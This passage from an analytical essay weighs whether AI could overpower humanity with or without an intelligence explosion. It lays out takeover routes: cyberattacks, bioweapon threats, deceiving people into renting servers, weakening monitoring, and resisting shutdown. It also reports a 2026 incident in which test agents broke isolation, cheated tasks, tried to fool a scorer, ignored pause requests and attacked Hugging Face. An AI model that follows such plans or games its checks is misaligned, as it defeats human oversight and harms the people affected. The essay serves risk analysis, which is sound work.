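At the slowest of these rates, a follower might make up the difference by buying more chips, but at the fastest, it would take 64 followers to match the leader, even if their capabilities could be added together.

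During an intelligence explosion the doubling time gets shorter, so a constant lead in time gives a growing advantage. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, where r was 1.5, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 36 after 3.9 years. When r is 0.5 and growth is slowing down, the advantage from the same lead falls from a factor of 1.2 to 1.1 over that period.

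All of these numbers are for a follower that takes the same path exactly six months later. A real follower could catch up by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff. The leader might also slow the follower down, perhaps by buying up chips or sabotaging its computers. Being 64 times as capable at research does not make an AI 64 times as powerful, since it may take years to build weapons or factories from a good design.

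### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a very rapid takeoff.) Both expected machine intelligence to bring dramatic change, and Hanson thought the world economy might double every month or so. They mainly disagreed about whether the improvements would stay with the project that made them or spread to everyone else.

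Yudkowsky distinguished a process that improves things from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats didn't change how natural selection works. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would use its results to change the process that produced them, so Yudkowsky thought historical growth rates were a poor guide to what it could do.

His best precedent for one group outrunning the rest was humans. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, but a fairly small set of changes in our ancestors led to a series of further changes, and nothing similar happened in chimpanzees. Humans then took over the planet without having to trade with chimpanzees or share discoveries with them. This is good evidence that a modest difference in brains can produce an enormous difference in power, but weaker evidence that one AI company could outrun its competitors,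 because companies can read each other's research papers and hire each other's engineers.

Yudkowsky also had to explain why existing self-improving programs had not caused an intelligence explosion. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can be applied to itself, but it becomes slightly faster once and then has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, an early AI program, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for making revisions, but it eventually stopped finding useful ones. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", since only a narrow range of returns on self-improvement would produce progress at a pace people could follow.

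He supported this with a calculation. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered this range small compared with the full range of steps a takeoff might need, so the takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. But the calculation covers only the AI's own thinking, and modern AI research also has to wait for experiments and training. Partly for this reason, Forethought considers a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely.

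Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on such a short takeoff. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that an explosion lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". A commenter replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The answer was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. With a two-year takeoff, then, speed is not enough unless the project also stays hidden or protected.

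### Hanson's case for trade and leakage

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that can improve one another. It would keep the best versions to itself until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights,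 which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also compared earlier transformations. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards. Competitors tend to stay closer together when they can copy one another. They also tend to stay closer when they need one another's products, because a winner's gains benefit its suppliers too. Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

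Hanson doubted that AI research would yield enough powerful insights for one project to get far ahead of the others. Twenty insights that each doubled a project's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but Hanson thought that even this would not let a single AI take over the world. He expected AI systems to improve mostly by accumulating knowledge, much of which developers could share or sell.

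Much therefore depended on how much an AI project could do for itself. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a fraction f of a group's work becomes n times as fast, the group as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/[(1 − f) + f/n]

A project that relied on the outside world for half of its work could never advance more than twice as fast as that world, however quickly it did the other half. If it relied on others for 10% of its work, the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 1%, a hundred times. To advance much faster than the rest of the world, a project would have to be almost self-sufficient.

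Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, might make a project nearly self-sufficient. Research might also depend less on people if human brains emulated on computers could do it. If the emulations ran a thousand times as fast as biological brains, a one-day lead would amount to nearly three years of work. But he added that the first emulations would bring no special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed.

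Hanson objected that it would be hard for an AI to build the necessary equipment unnoticed. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order proteins by post and start building with them. Hanson replied that this assumed an extremely intelligent AI, one that would know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's, having done nothing visible except buy them.

AI development since 2008 has given each of them some support. AI companies depend on vast amounts of data and on chips from a long international supply chain, as Hanson would have expected. But AI now does some of the work of improving AI, which Engelbart's tools never could. AI companies also try to prevent leaks, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

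### When a faster race shortens the lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by historical analogy that a slower takeoff might be enough to give one side such an advantage. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably not decisive for much of history but was decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution, when technology changed faster. If AI sped up progress by another factor of 10 to 100, a lead of about four months to three years might be decisive.

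Kokotajlo later corrected an important mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. But if 90% of each project's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars forward. The leader may still gain a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

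For example, 100 secret ideas would amount to a two-year lead over a rival that gained 50 ideas a year. If faster public research raised the rival's rate to 500 a year, the same secrets would keep it behind for only about ten weeks. The earlier calculation assumed that the lead stayed at six months. But if the doubling time fell from twelve months to one and the lead shrank in proportion, to two weeks, the leader would still be ahead by a factor of only 1.4.

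Faster progress helps the leader only if the leader produces much of it. An intelligence explosion inside one secretive company could give that company a decisive strategic advantage, but equally fast progress spread across the industry might not give anyone such an advantage. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

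The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a section to Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only a modest share of the world's output. A project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same size.

One reader objected that an AI would not have to outproduce the whole world, since it could try to overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that a very productive company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other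 technologies.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated competition between two economic blocs. In some simulations the trailing bloc caught up as technology spread, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Acting early helped the trailing bloc far more than acting late, and intervention generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way. A bloc could also become dominant without an explosion, but this happened more slowly and left more opportunity to respond. This supports the idea that gradual progress gives people time, if they act before the gap becomes large. However, Sytsma did not model loss of control, so his results concern which humans would gain an advantage over others.

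### From a lead to control

An AI with a large lead in capability would still have to turn that lead into control of the physical world. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, has since described in more detail how this might happen. He expects the explosion to begin before AI matches humans at everything, because AI only has to make AI research much more productive to start it. The explosion could then spread to the physical economy as existing factories started producing robots.

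Each takeover method he describes would weaken one of humanity's starting advantages. Cyberattacks could give AI systems control of computers and other infrastructure, while copies of the AI in many places would make it hard to switch off. A threat to release biological weapons might deter governments from attacking, and robot armies could make up for a lack of human soldiers. The AI could also offer technology to countries that cooperated with it, which would divide the institutions meant to resist it.

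A system would not need a vast lead to attempt some of these. Threatening people with a biological weapon requires a smaller lead than ruling them. But an explosion would make the combination more likely to succeed, because people would have to defend against technologies they had never seen. Shulman believes the outcome would depend heavily on whether AI systems had acceptable goals before the explosion, and he is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky. He thinks governments could more easily agree on a response if researchers could examine an AI's thoughts and found it planning a takeover.

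The type of explosion also affects who could stop it. Forethought expects power to be more widely distributed when AI progress depends on more of the physical economy:

| What drives the explosion | Who would control it | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
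| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence from the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same owners, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry | The countries above, China, the Gulf states and many others | Broadly distributed |

If an intelligence explosion came from better software alone, power might end up with one country or even one company, whose leaders could use obedient AI to stage a coup. The same concentration would help AI systems that rebelled, because they would already have the chips and algorithms they needed to keep improving. If the explosion relied on new factories, the systems would need Dutch machinery, Taiwanese chip plants, mines and power stations for years, so people in many countries would have a chance to notice and refuse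 to cooperate.

If all five premises hold, the strong version of the necessity claim follows, and preventing an intelligence explosion would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Smaller rebellions could still do serious harm. A gradual explosion spread over many countries might never put a single system far enough ahead of everyone else to take over. If gradual progress only usually gives people enough time to respond, the argument supports just the weak version, that a takeover without an explosion is possible but much less likely.

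## Could AI overpower humanity without an intelligence explosion?

To refute the strong version of the claim, a critic has to describe a takeover in which at least one premise of the argument for that claim fails. Writers have proposed four main routes to such a takeover. AI systems might win through sheer numbers. They might become dangerous through slow progress in a few skills. People might hand over so much work to AI that they could no longer take it back. Or AI might become superhuman by continuing to improve at its present steady pace.

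### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI could defeat people without being cleverer than them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained it could then use the same chips to run a huge number of copies.

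Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed 10^30 arithmetic operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years of running time, or enough to run 317 million copies for a year. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6% of that population. Karnofsky gives a range of 5 to 10%.

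His arithmetic is right, but it yields a total running time, and the number of copies at work at any moment also depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the chips could run 317 million copies side by side. If it took only three months, the chips must be four times as fast, and they could run about 1.3 billion. The result also changes a great deal with the two assumptions:

| Operations to train the system | Operations a second to run a copy | Copies working for a year |
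|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3.2 million |
| 10^28 | 10^15 | 320,000 |

Cotra's central estimate for running a copy was about 10^15, though Karnofsky notes that her central estimate for training was also higher than his, which would more than offset the difference. If human-level AI took much less computation to train than either of them assumed, there might be only as many first-generation copies as a very large company has employees. The calculation also leaves out memory, which limits how many copies a chip can run.

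Karnofsky expected the population of AI copies to grow into the billions. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could find ways to run more copies on each chip. But the second method is a feedback loop that Ord calls an efficiency explosion, so a critic who wants a route without any explosion can count only the starting population and whatever extra computing power it could buy.

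Karnofsky argued that AI systems would first need somewhere safe to run, so that people could not simply switch off their servers. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, or they might stay on a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. Once they had weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Restricting AI to a few copies might not prevent this, because a copy that escaped would have plenty of unused computing power to spread into.

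Karnofsky also doubted that a balance of power between companies or governments would protect people. If AI systems everywhere had goals that differed from people's and were willing to cooperate with one another, their total strength would matter more than how many owners they had. His essay simply assumes both conditions. Several hundred million copies would just be a very large workforce if those conditions didn't hold, but if they did, the premise that AI of human ability could not outmatch humanity looks doubtful.

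### Slow progress and narrow skills

An AI might also overpower people before it could do much to improve AI. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), Alex Mennen distinguished the point where AI becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI to start an explosion from the point where it becomes sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its goals to gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI could not yet do much AI research in 2017, so Mennen thought it would not be very surprising if that skill proved especially hard for it. In that case, an AI might find a weakness in human society to exploit, or become very good at another kind of engineering, before any explosion began.

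The thresholds could still come in this order, but the evidence since 2017 makes that look less likely. METR's study of Anthropic found that AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, but nobody has shown that they are close to being able to take over the world.

Mennen also thought that an AI might choose not to start an explosion even if it could. If it could not make sure that a more intelligent successor would share its preferences, building one would put its goals at risk. However, this would prevent an explosion only if the decision were up to the AI, and at present companies decide when to train a new model.

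In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala asked which skills an AI would need to overpower humanity and how good it would have to be at them. He argued that a very fast takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage but not necessary. An AI that had been through such a takeoff would be so far ahead at everything that there would be no need to consider particular skills. Without one, a small lead in a single skill might be enough, provided that attack is easier than defence. Sotala's example was an AI that could spread disease faster than people could contain it and was moderately good at logistics and production. After the epidemic, it would build up its own infrastructure with factories it had bought legally.

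Sotala relied on the security writer Bruce Schneier for the claim that attack is easier than defense. Attackers usually exploit new technologies sooner than defenders, and they have to succeed only once. But Schneier also observed that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. It is unclear whether this will stay true as the available weapons improve.

The skill an AI needs also depends on its goals and on what it relies on. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might accept any number of human deaths, whereas one whose goal was to make living people happy would need a less destructive plan and probably more ability. An AI that got its electricity from power stations run by people could not safely destroy those people until it could run the stations itself. This dependence protects humanity for now, but Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's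 post, pointed out that the protection weakens as more infrastructure is automated.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also considered AI that could not dominate the world. He used the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning one that might kill ten million people or more. An AI with this advantage might attack even if it would probably fail, because waiting could be worse. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today. In a year its chance would be 40% if no rival AI had acted first, but there is an 80% risk that one would, leaving it with no chance. Waiting therefore gives it only an 8% chance, so it does better to attack now.

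Most rebellions of this kind might fail, so they do little to refute the strong version of the necessity claim. But they do mean that AI could kill millions of people even if an intelligence explosion were prevented. Sotala added that a disaster on this scale could disrupt governments and make it harder for them to stop the next AI.

### Handing over control

People might also give AI systems the power they needed. Sotala thought a company could put an AI in charge because doing so was profitable or because competitors had already done it. The AI might officially remain an adviser, but nobody would want to risk their job by ignoring advice that had never been wrong. According to Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the incentive to turn over control to AI would grow as it made up more of the economy.

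Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described in more detail how this could go wrong. It began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and the goals people really have. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime, because the number of reports shows immediately whether it has succeeded. An AI that ran a police force might learn to discourage complaints and conceal its mistakes. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, but as the systems became more complicated, they would need AI to help with that too. Companies and legislatures might drift away from their real goals in the same way. Many people would be getting richer, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

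Christiano's second concern was AI that seeks influence for itself. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that wanted influence would have good reason to score well, so training might not remove it. Once in use, it would make itself useful and appear harmless. Eventually society might depend on such systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. With society that dependent, the systems would have less reason to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might set off the failures, but the change could also happen quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and their forces ignored it.

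In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared this situation to having delegated all your work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to go back to the old arrangement.

In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if no AI set out to gain power. Governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a strong reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, that reason would be much weaker. People would struggle to use their remaining political power to protect their share of the economy, because those who controlled the wealth would also have more political influence.

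Whether these cases count as rebellion depends on what happens when people try to take back control. An army of machines that ignores its orders is rebelling, even if nobody fires a shot. People may hold back only because the AI already controls any forces that could win. By contrast, an AI police force that discourages complaints is pursuing the target it was given, and its superiors may never tell it to stop. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people might lose control of their future to machines that had never disobeyed anyone. That loss could be as permanent and as bad as a takeover, but it would not be a successful rebellion, so it does not bear on the necessity claim.

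Christiano's influence-seeking systems do bear on this question, because they would defy people and win without having to seize control of hardware, institutions and weapons. People would already have handed that control over. Christiano thought speed could matter, and called a fast takeoff a possible "key risk factor", but he was still scared of what might happen if the process took several years.

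### Steady progress

In November 2026 Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that it was not obvious why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the progress AI was already making. In three years, AI had gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and nobody counted this as an explosion. He expected AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years if it kept improving at the same rate. If he was right, a large enough gap between AI and people could open up without an explosion.

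Smith also doubted that smooth progress in AI would have smooth effects. Electrification, for example, raised a factory's productivity rapidly once it became worth adopting, and then the gains tailed off. The same could be true of an AI's power to do harm. A system that improved a little every month might at first fail nearly every time it tried to break into a certain kind of network, but succeed most of the time within a year.

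But even if steady progress and an explosion lead to the same place, they give people very different amounts of time. In the earlier example of the growth equation, where capability starts at 1, it takes this long to reach higher levels:

| Returns to research (r) | Capability reaches 100 | Capability reaches 1,000 | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 years | 122 years | 86 years |
| 1 | 9.2 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
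| 1.5 | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 3 months |

Suppose people could still stop a rebellious AI when its capability was 100, but not when it was 1,000. With steady exponential growth (r = 1), they would have more than four years to react after it reached 100. In an explosion, they would have about three months. These figures are only illustrative, and four years might not be enough, but someone who accepts Smith's view of where AI is heading can still think an explosion would be much more dangerous.

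Steady progress also doesn't explain how one AI would get far enough ahead of the others to dominate them. A takeover follows more easily from Smith's argument when it is combined with Karnofsky's, in which the AI systems cooperate and none needs to be in the lead.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in a 2021 report. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and the probability he gives each one assumes that the earlier premises are true.

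| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, can make and carry out plans, and understand how to gain power in the real world | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that people still find attractive to use | 40% |
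| Some systems in use seek power in such ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 5.1%, and Carlsmith put the overall risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

None of these premises requires an explosion. By "highly capable", Carlsmith meant better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. People could build such a system through decades of ordinary work. An explosion would most affect the chance that damaging behaviour goes on to disempower humanity, which Carlsmith put at 40%. If that chance were 10% without an explosion, and nothing else changed, the total risk would be 1.3%. If the strong version of the necessity claim were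 true, the risk without an explosion would be zero.

Carlsmith's estimates are personal judgements, and he did not give separate ones for worlds with and without an intelligence explosion, so we cannot tell from them how much of the danger would remain without one. But they show that someone can arrive at a substantial risk estimate from premises about capability, incentives and control, without assuming that AI improves itself.

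### The attack on Hugging Face

During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents (running copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

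The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from these 198. The agents quickly worked out how to get correct answers by cheating. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

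Investigators found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it lacked permission, then continued when another agent posted "GO", as though that were permission. Others refused to take part.

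The agents were fairly good at working together. One coordinator assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks to get information for the rest. They also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes came into conflict.

This was a rebellion by AI far below superintelligence. The main model involved was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model. The agents also cooperated on a large scale without anyone having arranged it, which makes one of Karnofsky's assumptions more plausible. But they were not trying to overthrow anyone. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created, but the ones the investigators found were small tests of a method for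 fooling the scorer.

The agents also could not hold on to what they gained. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, had their runs end around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, and the company cut off the agents' access the next day. Other agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems, but the agents still depended on OpenAI's chips to run, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs on 19 July.

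OpenAI had also left out many of its usual safeguards. It later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This is reassuring about that behaviour, but the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Cotra gave a more alarming personal assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. This was a judgement about severity, not a 50% probability of takeover. She went on to describe what would still have to happen:

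1. Agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the monitoring that might expose it and draw newer, more capable models into the group.
3. The company delegates more and more of its work to these systems, until they control the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on them, which gives them a chance to seize power by force.

Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps resemble the routes that Karnofsky and Christiano described, because they combine large numbers of AI systems with growing human dependence on them. But Cotra also expects extremely rapid advances in AI, and in her scenario AI systems develop their own successors, so it is not a clear example of a takeover without an intelligence explosion.

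### Would people use the extra time?

Even if AI systems might rebel and cooperate, someone could argue that takeover requires an explosion because slower routes would give people time to stop them. Mennen agreed with much of this. He thought that without an explosion, AI would be only moderately more capable than people, so its attempts to gain power would be more likely to fail. He also thought that containing it would be more useful, and that people could see the danger coming and correct the AI's goals. A commenter on his article added that people might keep up for a while by using brain-computer interfaces.

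The events before the Hugging Face attack count against this reply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system, but the people in charge of the repair did not understand why the messages mattered. The company resumed its tests, and the agents were soon communicating again. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

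After the attack, OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some of its training, put its largest planned training run on hold and began requiring monitoring where it had not before. This is roughly what defenders of the necessity claim predict, that a survivable failure will lead people to take precautions. But OpenAI took these precautions only after an actual attack on another company.

Future warnings may also be harder to see. The agents in July were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Cotra thinks that agents trying to fool human investigators could hide their activity much better. Christiano had already warned in 2019 that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never experience a medium-sized one that persuaded them to take expensive precautions. Karnofsky compared the situation to a civil war, in which there are usually signs of trouble but the fighting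 can start very quickly once the rebels see an opportunity.

These arguments refute the strong claim that AI could overpower humanity only after an intelligence explosion. Christiano's influence-seeking systems could take over after years of useful work, once people depended on them too heavily to resist. Nobody has shown that this is likely, but it does not require AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate. Having time to respond would allow people to prevent such a takeover but would not guarantee that they did, and OpenAI's six weeks of missed warnings show how they might fail.

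The weak version holds up better. An explosion would leave people less time to correct their mistakes, and both Mennen and Christiano thought it would make the problem worse. It is harder to say how much less likely a takeover would be without one, partly because a small yearly risk adds up over time. Suppose an explosion would bring a 15% chance of takeover. Without an explosion, a 0.5% chance every year would add up to about 14% over 30 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. For takeover to be much less likely without an explosion, the yearly risk would have to be very low or fall as people learned to control AI. It could rise instead if people kept handing over more of their armies, companies and governments.

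## Why would an intelligence explosion not be enough?

An intelligence explosion would produce one or more extremely capable AI systems, but it would lead to a takeover only if at least one of them had both a reason to defy people and the means to win. Superhuman intelligence alone would not determine either, because a system's reasons would also depend on its goals, and its means on what it knew and could control.

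### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* prefers the word "efficiency", because "intelligence" has too many connotations. A chess program that looks further ahead will win more games, but it won't start to care whether its opponent enjoys them. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a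 slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, who might schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A superintelligence could value human welfare if its designers managed to give it that goal, but Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build one that cared only about calculating the digits of pi.

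### How a harmless goal could lead to conflict

A machine that wanted only to calculate pi might sound harmless. The usual reason for thinking otherwise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a chess-playing robot. Suppose that the robot is very capable and wants only to play and win at chess. It would then have reason to do several things that nobody asked for:

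- It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
- It would protect its goal, because a future self that preferred draughts would stop playing chess.
- It would improve its own software, because a better program wins more games.
- It would copy itself onto other machines, so that the loss of one copy mattered less.
- It would acquire more computers and money, which Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) imagines it spending on chess books and tutors.

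The robot's goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting people. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He added that blocking one of these behaviours might not help, because a capable robot would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

Bostrom argues that even an AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources without end. Suppose it has made 32 and is 99% sure that it counted correctly. If each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, a second check makes it 99.9% sure and a third 99.99%. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. With no other goal, the AI would have no better use for its time, so it might build more and more equipment for checking.

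This holds only if the checks use up nothing the AI values. If it also cared slightly about leaving resources for people, and considered each extra check as bad as a 1 in 10,000 loss in certainty, it would stop after three. A little concern for others could therefore prevent a great deal of harm in this case, though probably not if the AI had much more to gain.

Bostrom expected unlimited resource acquisition mainly from a superintelligence with no serious opposition. He thought an AI without the technology to turn raw materials into something useful might find it pointless to collect them, and one surrounded by equally powerful rivals would face strategic considerations that he did not claim to understand fully. So an intelligence explosion could strengthen an AI's motive to seize power as well as its ability to do so.

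### Would AI want enough power to take over?

Thorstad, who also rejects the singularity hypothesis, has made a detailed case against this reasoning. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
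3. Many of them would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad does not dispute the first claim, but he thinks the case for catastrophe needs the third. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few seek control of the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

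The chess robot has no such scruples because chess is its only goal. So a lot depends on whether people would build anything like it. Thorstad agrees that AI systems will probably have goals somewhat different from the ones people intended, but an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would fit that description. A takeover would require a much larger error. The AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

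The best-known laboratory examples fall well short of this. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value keys for their own sake. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such agents are very simple, and that a language model trained on most of human knowledge would understand the mistake. He tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

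That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do when trying to complete a difficult task. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took part even though they recognised the attack was unethical. This counts against relying on moral understanding, but it doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim, because the agents were not seeking control of the world.

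Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that AI would seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), is based on counting possible goals. In a simplified example, an agent can end up in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten. Nine of its ten possible goals would give it a reason to stay on.

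Thorstad objects that this result depends on how someone maps the states. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 90 states, 90 of the 99 possible goals would favour going there. Perhaps most agents would go, in which case engineers could make them safe by building a Dreamland. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then counting states is a poor way to predict whether it would avoid being switched off.

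This is a good objection to the counting argument, but Omohundro's reasoning does not depend on counting. The chess robot avoids the "off" state because it cannot play chess there, and it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason. The remaining uncertainty is which goals training produces, and the theorem cannot settle that.

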